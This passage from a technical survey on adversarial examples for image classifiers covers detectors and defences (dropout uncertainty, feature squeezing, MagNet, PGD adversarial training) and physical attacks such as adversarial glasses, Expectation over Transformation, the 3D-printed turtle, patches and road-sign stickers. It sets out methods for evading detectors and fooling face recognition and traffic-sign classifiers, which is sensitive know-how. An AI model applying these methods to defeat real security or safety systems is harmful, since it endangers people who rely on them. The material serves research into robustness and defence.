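Setting $m$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images makes the penalty disappear once the altered image looks more typical than half of them. The attack evaded the detector, but the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, the largest for any of the ten methods on MNIST. People can begin to notice changes this large.

### Random neurons and blurring

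Feinman's other detector uses dropout, the technique of switching off random neurons that Papernot and McDaniel also used to measure uncertainty. It computes how much the probabilities $F_r(x)$ vary over $L$ runs on the same image:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

If every run gives the same answer, $U$ is zero. If half the runs are certain of "3" and half are certain of "7", $U$ is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged images with a value above 0.02. This caught 75% of the unaware attacker's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

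Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack put $U$ into the combined function $G$ in place of the detector's output, and the defence still caught 60% of the images. The attack worked poorly because $U$ depends on probabilities, which they had already found unsuitable for their original loss. If they had stopped there, they might have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

They then fixed several random selections of neurons, treated each as a separate network, and added up the attack's loss over all of them. An image that fools all of these networks will probably get the same wrong label whichever neurons the defender switches off, so $U$ stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10.

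Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work. The attacker cannot know which neurons will be switched off, so even with full access to the weights, the attack is nearly as hard as making images that transfer to an unknown network. The protection was still small in absolute terms. People could not see a change of 1.1, which is about 5/255 (0.02) per colour value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

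Blurring was a much weaker defence. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square stopped 80% of low-confidence adversarial images from fooling the classifier when the attacker didn't know about the blur. But averaging is the same kind of operation as a convolutional layer, so an informed attacker can treat the blur as the network's first layer. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the average change to the images did not increase.

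### Feature squeezing

Xu and his co-authors proposed another way to disturb the image. Feature squeezing removes detail that a classifier should not need, either by rounding colours to fewer levels or by smoothing each pixel with its neighbours. Rounding erases small changes to many pixels, and smoothing erases large changes to a few. The detector compares the network's probabilities $g$ for the original and the squeezed versions:

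$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \; \lVert g(x) - g(\text{squeeze}_k(x)) \rVert_1$$

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the network is certain of two different labels. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning scored above it. The table shows the results for successful adversarial images that an unaware attacker made with up to eleven attacks.

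| Dataset | All attacks: detected | FGSM: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 100% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 20.8% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 43.4% | 8.3% |

The detector did worst on FGSM, the simplest attack. Xu's group suspected that squeezing works better against small changes, and FGSM makes larger changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested an early version against an informed attacker. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran the search on the original and smoothed versions only. After each step they checked whether the image also passed the full detector, and they restarted from several random points. The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.601, and the altered images scored as less suspicious on average than the originals (0.168 compared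 with 0.225).

The MNIST result was more open to dispute because the average change was 4.76. Xu's group reran the attack on its own MNIST network with a far stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the two targeted versions on 44% and 24%. When Xu and colleagues also clipped the changes at 0.3 per pixel (77/255), success fell to 1% or less. That last figure is weak evidence about attackers who face such a limit, because He's attack minimises the L2 distance and would need redesigning to make good use of an L∞ budget. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings for existing attacks could evade the combined detector with little visible distortion.

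### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combined detection with repair. It trains autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, only on ordinary images. If an autoencoder reproduces an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the detector rejects it. If the image passes, the classifier receives the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original. This substitution should remove small adversarial changes.

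MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of images from the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, when the attacker knew only the classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. MagNet's results were less impressive when Xu's group compared it with feature squeezing at matched false alarm rates, using the group's own set of attacks. MagNet caught 92% of adversarial images on MNIST, compared with 69% for feature squeezing, but only 50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61%.

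Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker with all the weights could defeat MagNet. They claimed protection against one who knew the design but not the weights. They tested this claim without the detectors, using eight trained autoencoders and picking one at random for each test. The attacker prepared images using one of the eight. Accuracy averaged about 81%. It was zero when the attacker had picked the same autoencoder, which happened by chance one time in eight, and about 92% otherwise.

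The test assumed that the attacker would prepare each image for a single autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 of their own autoencoders and searched for images that fooled all of them. They also made their copies of the detectors stricter than the defender's, to allow for differences between the two. The attack, which had no access to the defender's autoencoders, produced the chosen label on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

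### Combining weak defences

Several defences that each make an attack slightly harder might together make it much harder. Warren He and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10 with Gong's, Metzen's and Feinman's kernel density detectors, rejecting an image if any of the three flagged it. To attack the combination, they put the largest of the three detector outputs into Carlini and Wagner's combined function. The average L2 change needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes were still invisible.

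Part of the reason is that adversarial images transfer between detectors as well as between classifiers. Images that He and colleagues made to fool Metzen's detector also fooled the kernel density detector 92% of the time and Gong's 51% of the time. In the other direction, images made for the kernel density detector fooled Gong's only 21% of the time and Metzen's 18%. The detectors therefore did not share all their weaknesses, but an attacker can optimise against all three at once without relying on shared ones.

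He's group also broke a defence designed from the start to combine several classifiers. Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné had trained one general classifier and a set of specialists. Each specialist handled either a set of classes that adversarial images tend to confuse or the remaining classes. Disagreement among the classifiers suggested that an image was adversarial. On MNIST, He's group found images on which the general classifier and every relevant specialist agreed on the wrong label, with an average change of 2.50, about 81% more than for a single network.

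### Whether detection is easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images, which defenders had turned to, is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε, meaning that it accepts the original image and rejects every image within ε that the classifier mislabels. If an attacker moves the original by at most ε/2, the defender can search all images within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original is in that region. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly, and giving the altered image the same label makes a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

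The search would take far too long to be practical, but researchers can use the proof to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built, which suggests that the tests had been too weak. The proof also covers detectors from 2025 and 2026. Anyone who claims to detect nearly all adversarial images within 8/255 (0.031) is also claiming that a classifier, however slow, could label nearly all images correctly after changes of up to 4/255 (0.016).

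## Training against many-step attacks: the MIT models

In June 2017 a group at MIT showed that adversarial training could work against many-step attacks, at least on small images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked every training image with PGD and trained the network on the altered images. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their MNIST network still classified 89.3% of test images correctly, and their CIFAR-10 network 45.8%. The defence held up better than any other from 2017 that lacked a mathematical proof, and an independent test in 2018 largely confirmed the results.

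### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Mądry's group let an attacker alter each image first, within the budget, and minimised the average loss that remained:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and their correct labels $y$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that make the resulting average loss as small as possible. The study of such problems, called robust optimisation, goes back to work by Abraham Wald in 1939.

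The training objective measures the worst-case loss over a set of allowed changes to each image, so a low value guarantees robustness to every attack that stays within that set. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69. If the average worst-case loss were 0.0069, no allowed attack could fool the network on more than 1% of images. But this guarantee requires the true maximum loss, and a real attack may not find it.

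Earlier adversarial training also fits this objective, but it solves the inner problem more crudely, with a single FGSM step. Two groups had already studied versions of the min-max problem in 2015, also with one-step attackers. One reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly, so Mądry and colleagues took the result as a sign that tests with FGSM alone are unreliable.

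### The training loop

Mądry's group solved the inner problem with PGD, in essence Kurakin's iterative method with a random starting point. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take $k$ PGD steps on each image.
4. Replace each original image with its attacked version and keep the correct label.
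5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

On MNIST the group used an attack with 40 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3 (77/255). On CIFAR-10 it used 7 steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255 (0.031). The group trained the network only on attacked images, whereas Kurakin's group had left half of each batch unaltered.

### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

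In the last step, the program treats the attacked image as fixed while it adjusts the weights. But new weights may have a different worst-case image, so it isn't obvious that this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which it does. Let φ(θ) be the loss on one image after the worst allowed change. If only one change δ* is the worst, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then

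$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta;\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

The defender can then find the worst-case image, ignore the fact that it depends on the weights, and compute the gradient there as usual.

Suppose the network has a single weight θ and the attacker has only two options for changing the image, which produce losses of 1 + θ and 3 − θ. At θ = 2, the losses are 3 and 1, so the first option is the worst case. Its loss has a slope of +1, so training lowers θ and the worst-case loss falls, as the theorem predicts. At θ = 1, both losses are 2. Following the first option's slope down to θ = 0.9 reduces its loss to 1.9 but raises the other to 2.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that any worst-case change to the image gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, but this can fail when the options tie, as they do here.

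The group discussed two other gaps. The first is that its networks contain units whose output has creases, where the slope jumps, so the loss is not smooth everywhere. The group argued that training would practically never land on a crease. The second, more serious gap is that PGD stops at a local maximum, a point where no small step raises the loss, and a higher one may exist elsewhere in the budget. Mądry and colleagues replied that the theorem still applies if the attacker is confined to a region where the local maximum is the highest point. Training then reduces the loss at the adversarial image PGD found, but the theorem does not guarantee a reduction elsewhere in the budget. One-step training had failed because losses remained high at points its attack did not reach, so the argument for PGD had to rest on experiments.

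### Does PGD find the worst case?

Mądry's group started PGD from many random points around the same image and compared the losses it reached. The loss rose quickly and levelled off in much the same way from every start. Across about 100,000 restarts, the final values were close together, with no extreme outliers. The pattern held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the directions from the original image to their end points were nearly perpendicular to each other. There were many separate local maxima of about the same height, so it hardly mattered which one PGD found.

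The group conjectured from this that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the image will find much higher losses than PGD. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such "first-order" attacks. Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power. They expected attackers without the network's weights to do even worse, because those attackers have less information.

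The conjecture does not rule out isolated maxima that PGD almost never reaches. If PGD reached one from only one starting point in a million, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. Restarts are also weak evidence when a network masks its gradients, because every run then fails for the same reason. The conjecture also applies only to attackers who stay within the stated budget and distance.

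### Why larger networks were needed

A simple boundary may separate two classes of images but still cut through the region of allowed changes around some of them. A robust boundary has to go around all of these regions, which makes it more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

On MNIST, the group started with a convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training worked even for the small networks, but after training with PGD at ε = 0.3, the small networks gave every image the same label.

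On CIFAR-10 the group compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The table, from the final version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, shows accuracy on test images with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
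| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained with FGSM showed label leaking and classified no images correctly under PGD. With PGD training, widening the network raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on clean images but only 2.1 under attack.

Width made a much larger difference on the training images, where the average loss under attack was 1.11 for the standard network and 0.0218 for the wide one. By the same arithmetic as before, a loss of 0.0218 means PGD fooled the wide network on at most about 3% of its training images, yet it fooled the network on 54% of test images. The wide network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

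### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table shows the accuracy of the two main networks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For transferred attacks, it shows accuracy under the most damaging one listed.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
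| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Transferred from a separately trained copy with the same defence | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| Transferred from a different architecture (MNIST) or an undefended network (CIFAR-10) | 95.4% | 85.6% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 random restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An undefended MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

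White-box attacks lowered accuracy more than transferred ones on both datasets, unlike on the one-step-trained ImageNet network that Tramèr's group had examined. On CIFAR-10, transferred attacks were much more effective when the attacker copied the defence. Images made on an undefended network left accuracy at 85.6%, almost the clean level, while images made on a copy trained the same way reduced it to 64.2%.

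Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". The attacker fooled the network more than half the time with changes that are hard to see.

### The public challenges

The group then invited outsiders to attack its networks. In *MNIST challenge* (2017), it released the architecture and training code but kept the weights of one trained network secret, publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them so that it could later prove it had not swapped the network. Entrants submitted altered copies of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. In July the group opened *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) on the same terms but with a limit of 8/255. It released the secret weights in October and December 2017 and continued both contests with white-box attacks. The table shows the lowest accuracies.

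| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secret, the group's own attacks | 96.08% | 63.39% |
| Weights secret, best outside entry | 92.76% (September 2017) | none lower |
| Weights public, the group's own attacks | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Weights public, best outside entry | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (by August 2018) |

Florian Tramèr reduced the MNIST score to 93.54% within a week by running PGD on three copies of the model he trained with the same defence. The best entry, AdvGAN, used a second neural network to generate the changes to the images.

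The white-box results are the better test of the conjecture. On MNIST, almost four years of new attacks lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points more than PGD with 50 restarts had. One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients and lowered accuracy only to 88.25%, so hidden gradients alone do not explain the network's robustness within the L∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD with ten restarts lowered accuracy to 45.21%, and the best new attack lowered it by only another half a percentage point.

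### What the robustness cost

On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered the wide network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Later robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks published up to 2024 with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 (for a budget of 8/255) and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet (for 4/255).

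Training was also slow. Attacking every image with seven steps multiplies the computation by about eight, and using 40 steps multiplies it by about 41. Mądry's group did not try ImageNet, where each pass takes far more computation and where Kurakin's group had gained nothing from many-step training. As of 2017, the method had succeeded only on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

### Outside the trained budget

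The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could exceed ε = 0.3 even slightly. The group found a likely reason, which was that some filters in the network's first layer had learned to act as thresholds. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker can make a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and a white one no lower than 0.7, so a filter that ignores everything below 0.3 removes all changes to the black background. At a limit of 0.35, some of those changes get through. Thresholding is much less useful for colour photographs, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy declined smoothly as the limit grew.

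The threshold filters also made the MNIST network look more robust to L2 attacks than it was. PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5 failed to find adversarial examples, but changes that large can turn one digit into another, so the apparent robustness could not be real. Mądry and colleagues later repeated the test with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the top label, and found the network far more fragile. They had not expected an attack with less information to do better than PGD, and suspected that the thresholds had masked the gradients. The network still resisted L2 attacks better than an ordinary one.

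Sharma and Chen made a related criticism in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), published in October as the MNIST challenge was ending. They dropped the limit of 0.3 per pixel and used an attack that keeps the sum of the changes small, which lets a few pixels change a lot. The resulting images fooled the network with little visible distortion. The group's claim covered only L∞ changes of up to 0.3, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows how narrow the claim was. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks and likewise reports that L1 and L2 attacks expose failures that L∞ tests miss.

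### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and record the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to Bunzel, the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network in July 2026 had 75.28% robust accuracy at the MIT group's budget of 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues had reported 74.97% robust accuracy at the same budget, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

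Both results still rely on adversarial training. Much of the gain since 2017 comes from extra training images made by diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that higher-quality generated images lead to more robust networks. When Wu and Song's group trained its smaller network on CIFAR-10 alone, the network had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 77.2% on clean images. When generated images made up 90% of the training mix, the figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. This fits the large gap between the MIT results on training and test images, and theories that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy does.

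Larger networks and longer training also helped. The same group's smaller network reached 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger network reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and the full 74.97% after 10,000.

*MeanSparse* (2024) introduced the post-training step used in the leaderboard's best entry. This step computes the average of each internal feature over the training set and blocks small variations around that average, so minor disturbances do not reach the next layer.

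*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher accuracy under attack, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The result is not directly comparable with the others, because the network behaves randomly and so was tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs.

On ImageNet, RobustBench's best network had an accuracy of 78.80% on clean images and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255, the usual L∞ budget for AutoAttack on that dataset. Work outside the leaderboard has reached higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% with a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% with generated images and larger models.

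Some of the recent progress may be an artefact of the generated images. Pan, Tang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these can closely resemble the benchmark's test images, which could inflate the scores.

Scale alone is also unlikely to close the remaining gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255. They estimated that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. They predicted from the results of many smaller networks that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack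 had altered to fool the group's best network. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted.

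## Printed photographs, road signs and a 3D-printed turtle

Entrants in the MIT challenges chose every pixel value in the image files they submitted. Someone trying to fool a security camera or a car has less control. They can alter an object, but the camera adds noise and blur, and the distance, angle and lighting keep changing. Most attacks designed for image files worked poorly under these conditions. By the end of 2017, researchers had built much more reliable physical attacks by accounting for changes in view during optimisation.

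### Photographs of printed pictures

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and gave the photographs to Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the adversarial changes. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. The group held the phone roughly parallel to the page in normal indoor lighting and did nothing to help the changes survive printing and photographing.

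Each test used 102 pictures. The table shows the network's accuracy on the adversarial versions with ε = 16/255 (0.063). The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
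| Many steps, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%. The attack that lowered accuracy most on digital files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin's group suggested that this was because many-step attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

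A further experiment supports this. The group used only pictures that, as digital files, had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. This should have helped the attacker, and it did for FGSM, whose destruction rate fell to 5.1%. But the rate rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two many-step attacks, so their high confidence apparently depended on exact pixel values.

The printed pictures also fooled a phone app that used a different model, but Kurakin and colleagues gave no success rate for this demonstration.

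### Glasses that fool face recognition

Kurakin's group changed every pixel slightly, whereas Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, also in 2016, made large changes to a small area, using printed spectacle frames that covered about 6% of a face image. They had found that a digital attack on the whole face needed an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels out of 255, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so such subtle changes were unlikely to survive on a real face.

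Sharif's group looked for one frame pattern $r$ that worked on a whole set $X$ of photographs of the wearer. To make the network recognise the wearer as person $t$, they solved

$$\min_{r} \; \sum_{x \in X} J(x + r,\, t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

The term $TV$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to capture accurately. $NPS$, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these penalties. The program also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at each step so that the pattern would still work if the glasses moved on the wearer's face.

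Three of the researchers wore the glasses to attack two networks whose weights they knew, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. For each attack they took 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, who stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and changed pose slightly between shots.

In the untargeted attacks, the wearers avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs. The wearer with the 80% result needed larger frames, because the normal ones had failed in every photograph. Of six targeted attempts to pass as a randomly chosen person, two succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. When the system accepted only confident matches, the two 88% results fell to 48% and 75%, and the two 16% results fell to zero. The frames' paper fronts cost about 22 cents to print.

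### The dispute of July 2017

These tests kept the camera close to the target and nearly straight in front of it. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this made physical attacks look more dangerous than they were. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it from many distances. If the attack works at only some of them, the car will recognise the sign in most frames, and a majority vote over recent frames will give the right answer.

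Lu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, tested this with YOLO, a detector that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. They computed adversarial versions of 100 photographed stop signs with three existing attacks, using large changes (51/255, or 0.2, for FGSM). They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO detected a stop sign.

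| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Kurakin's iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the results at that distance are weak evidence that the attacks failed.

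Lu's group then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one case it detected a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. The group gave no success rates for these drives, and acknowledged that its attack wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output unrelated to the stop-sign label.

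All three attacks had optimised the sign for a single view. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could make an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If no one could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

OpenAI replied on 17 July with *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples were fragile. Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye then optimised the picture over random changes of scale, and later over random rotations, shifts and noise as well. The resulting pictures fooled the network throughout the chosen ranges.

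Lu's group tested existing attacks against a detector, using stop signs and a moving car, while Athalye tested a new attack against a classifier, using a picture of a cat. Athalye's result refuted the idea that changes of scale and angle protect a classifier from every attack, but it did not show whether the new attack would work on a detector in a moving car.

### Expectation over Transformation

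The method behind OpenAI's pictures is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the usual targeted attack, which maximises the log-probability of the target label $\hat{y}$. EOT maximises its average over a distribution $T$ of transformations instead:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

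Here $t$ might rotate the image by 10 degrees, enlarge it and darken it slightly. The attacker chooses the range of each effect in advance.

Suppose there are only two zoom levels. One altered image gives the target label a probability of 99% at the first level and 0.1% at the second. Another gives it 60% at both. In an ordinary attack at the first level, the 99% image scores higher. Under EOT, that image scores (log 0.99 + log 0.001)/2 = −3.5, and the image that works at both levels scores higher, at log 0.6 = −0.5. The logarithm heavily penalises any view in which the attack fails completely.

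The attacker can't compute the average exactly, because the number of possible transformations is infinite. But the distribution of transformations does not depend on the image, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a random sample gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log P(\hat{y} \mid t_i(x'))$$

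Each step of the attack therefore works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ random transformations and apply each one to the current image.
2. Compute the gradient for each transformed image and trace it back through the transformation to the original pixels.
3. Average the gradients, move the image in that direction and return it to the budget, as in PGD.

Drawing new transformations at every step helps an attack keep working as the zoom level changes. Athalye and Sutskever compared three attacks on the cat picture with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and zoom levels from 1 to 5. Ordinary PGD worked only at the original size. An attack optimised for zoom levels of exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those levels but failed between them. EOT, which draws new transformations at every step, worked over the whole range. They also printed their EOT images and filmed them with a phone from several distances and angles.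 The attack still worked, though they gave no success rate.

The same method later defeated defences that transform their input at random.

### The turtle and the baseball

At the end of October 2017, Athalye and new co-authors, including Logan Engstrom, extended the method to solid objects. The attacker controls the colours on the object's surface, and the transformation is the process that turns this surface into a picture. For each sample, the program renders the object from a random direction and distance against a random background, then varies the brightness and colour of the image and adds noise. The colour variation was important because the group's 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately.

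The final version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports the following results. Each percentage is the share of views in which the network gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

| Test | Views with the chosen label |
|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, transformed by computer | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects, 100 views each | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% |
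| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% |

When the network did not assign the target label, it usually still misclassified the object. It sometimes classified the turtle as a revolver or holster, and the baseball as coffee or a bakery.

The turtle is strong evidence that a physical object can fool a classifier from many directions, but the group printed only two objects and knew the classifier's weights. The viewpoints came from people walking around the objects with a camera, so they were not a random sample. EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of transformations. A wider range generally requires a larger change to the object, and some of the changes were already easy to see.

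### A sticker that says "toaster"

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. They used EOT to design a round, brightly coloured sticker that an attacker could place beside any object. If $A(p, x, l, t)$ is image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after transformation $t$, the attack solves

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

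The average now covers different photographs and locations as well as rotations and sizes, so the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. In the group's main demonstration, the ImageNet network VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown's group optimised some patches on five ImageNet networks together, and others on four of them to attack the fifth. They tested each patch at several sizes, pasting it at random locations in 400 images for each size. The patches worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. The group argues that an ImageNet classifier learns to pick the most prominent object because it must give one label to a scene that may contain several, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any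 real object.

The patch transferred less well to an unrelated phone app, fooling it only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested that this was because they had not optimised the colours for printing. They also expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster and still find the banana.

### Stickers on stop signs

Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues posted an attack on real road signs in July 2017, the same month as the dispute over moving cars. The final version is Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Like EOT, the attack optimises an average over many views, but it combines computer-made variations with real photographs of the sign, in case the simulation misses some physical effect:

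$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta),\, \hat{y})\big]$$

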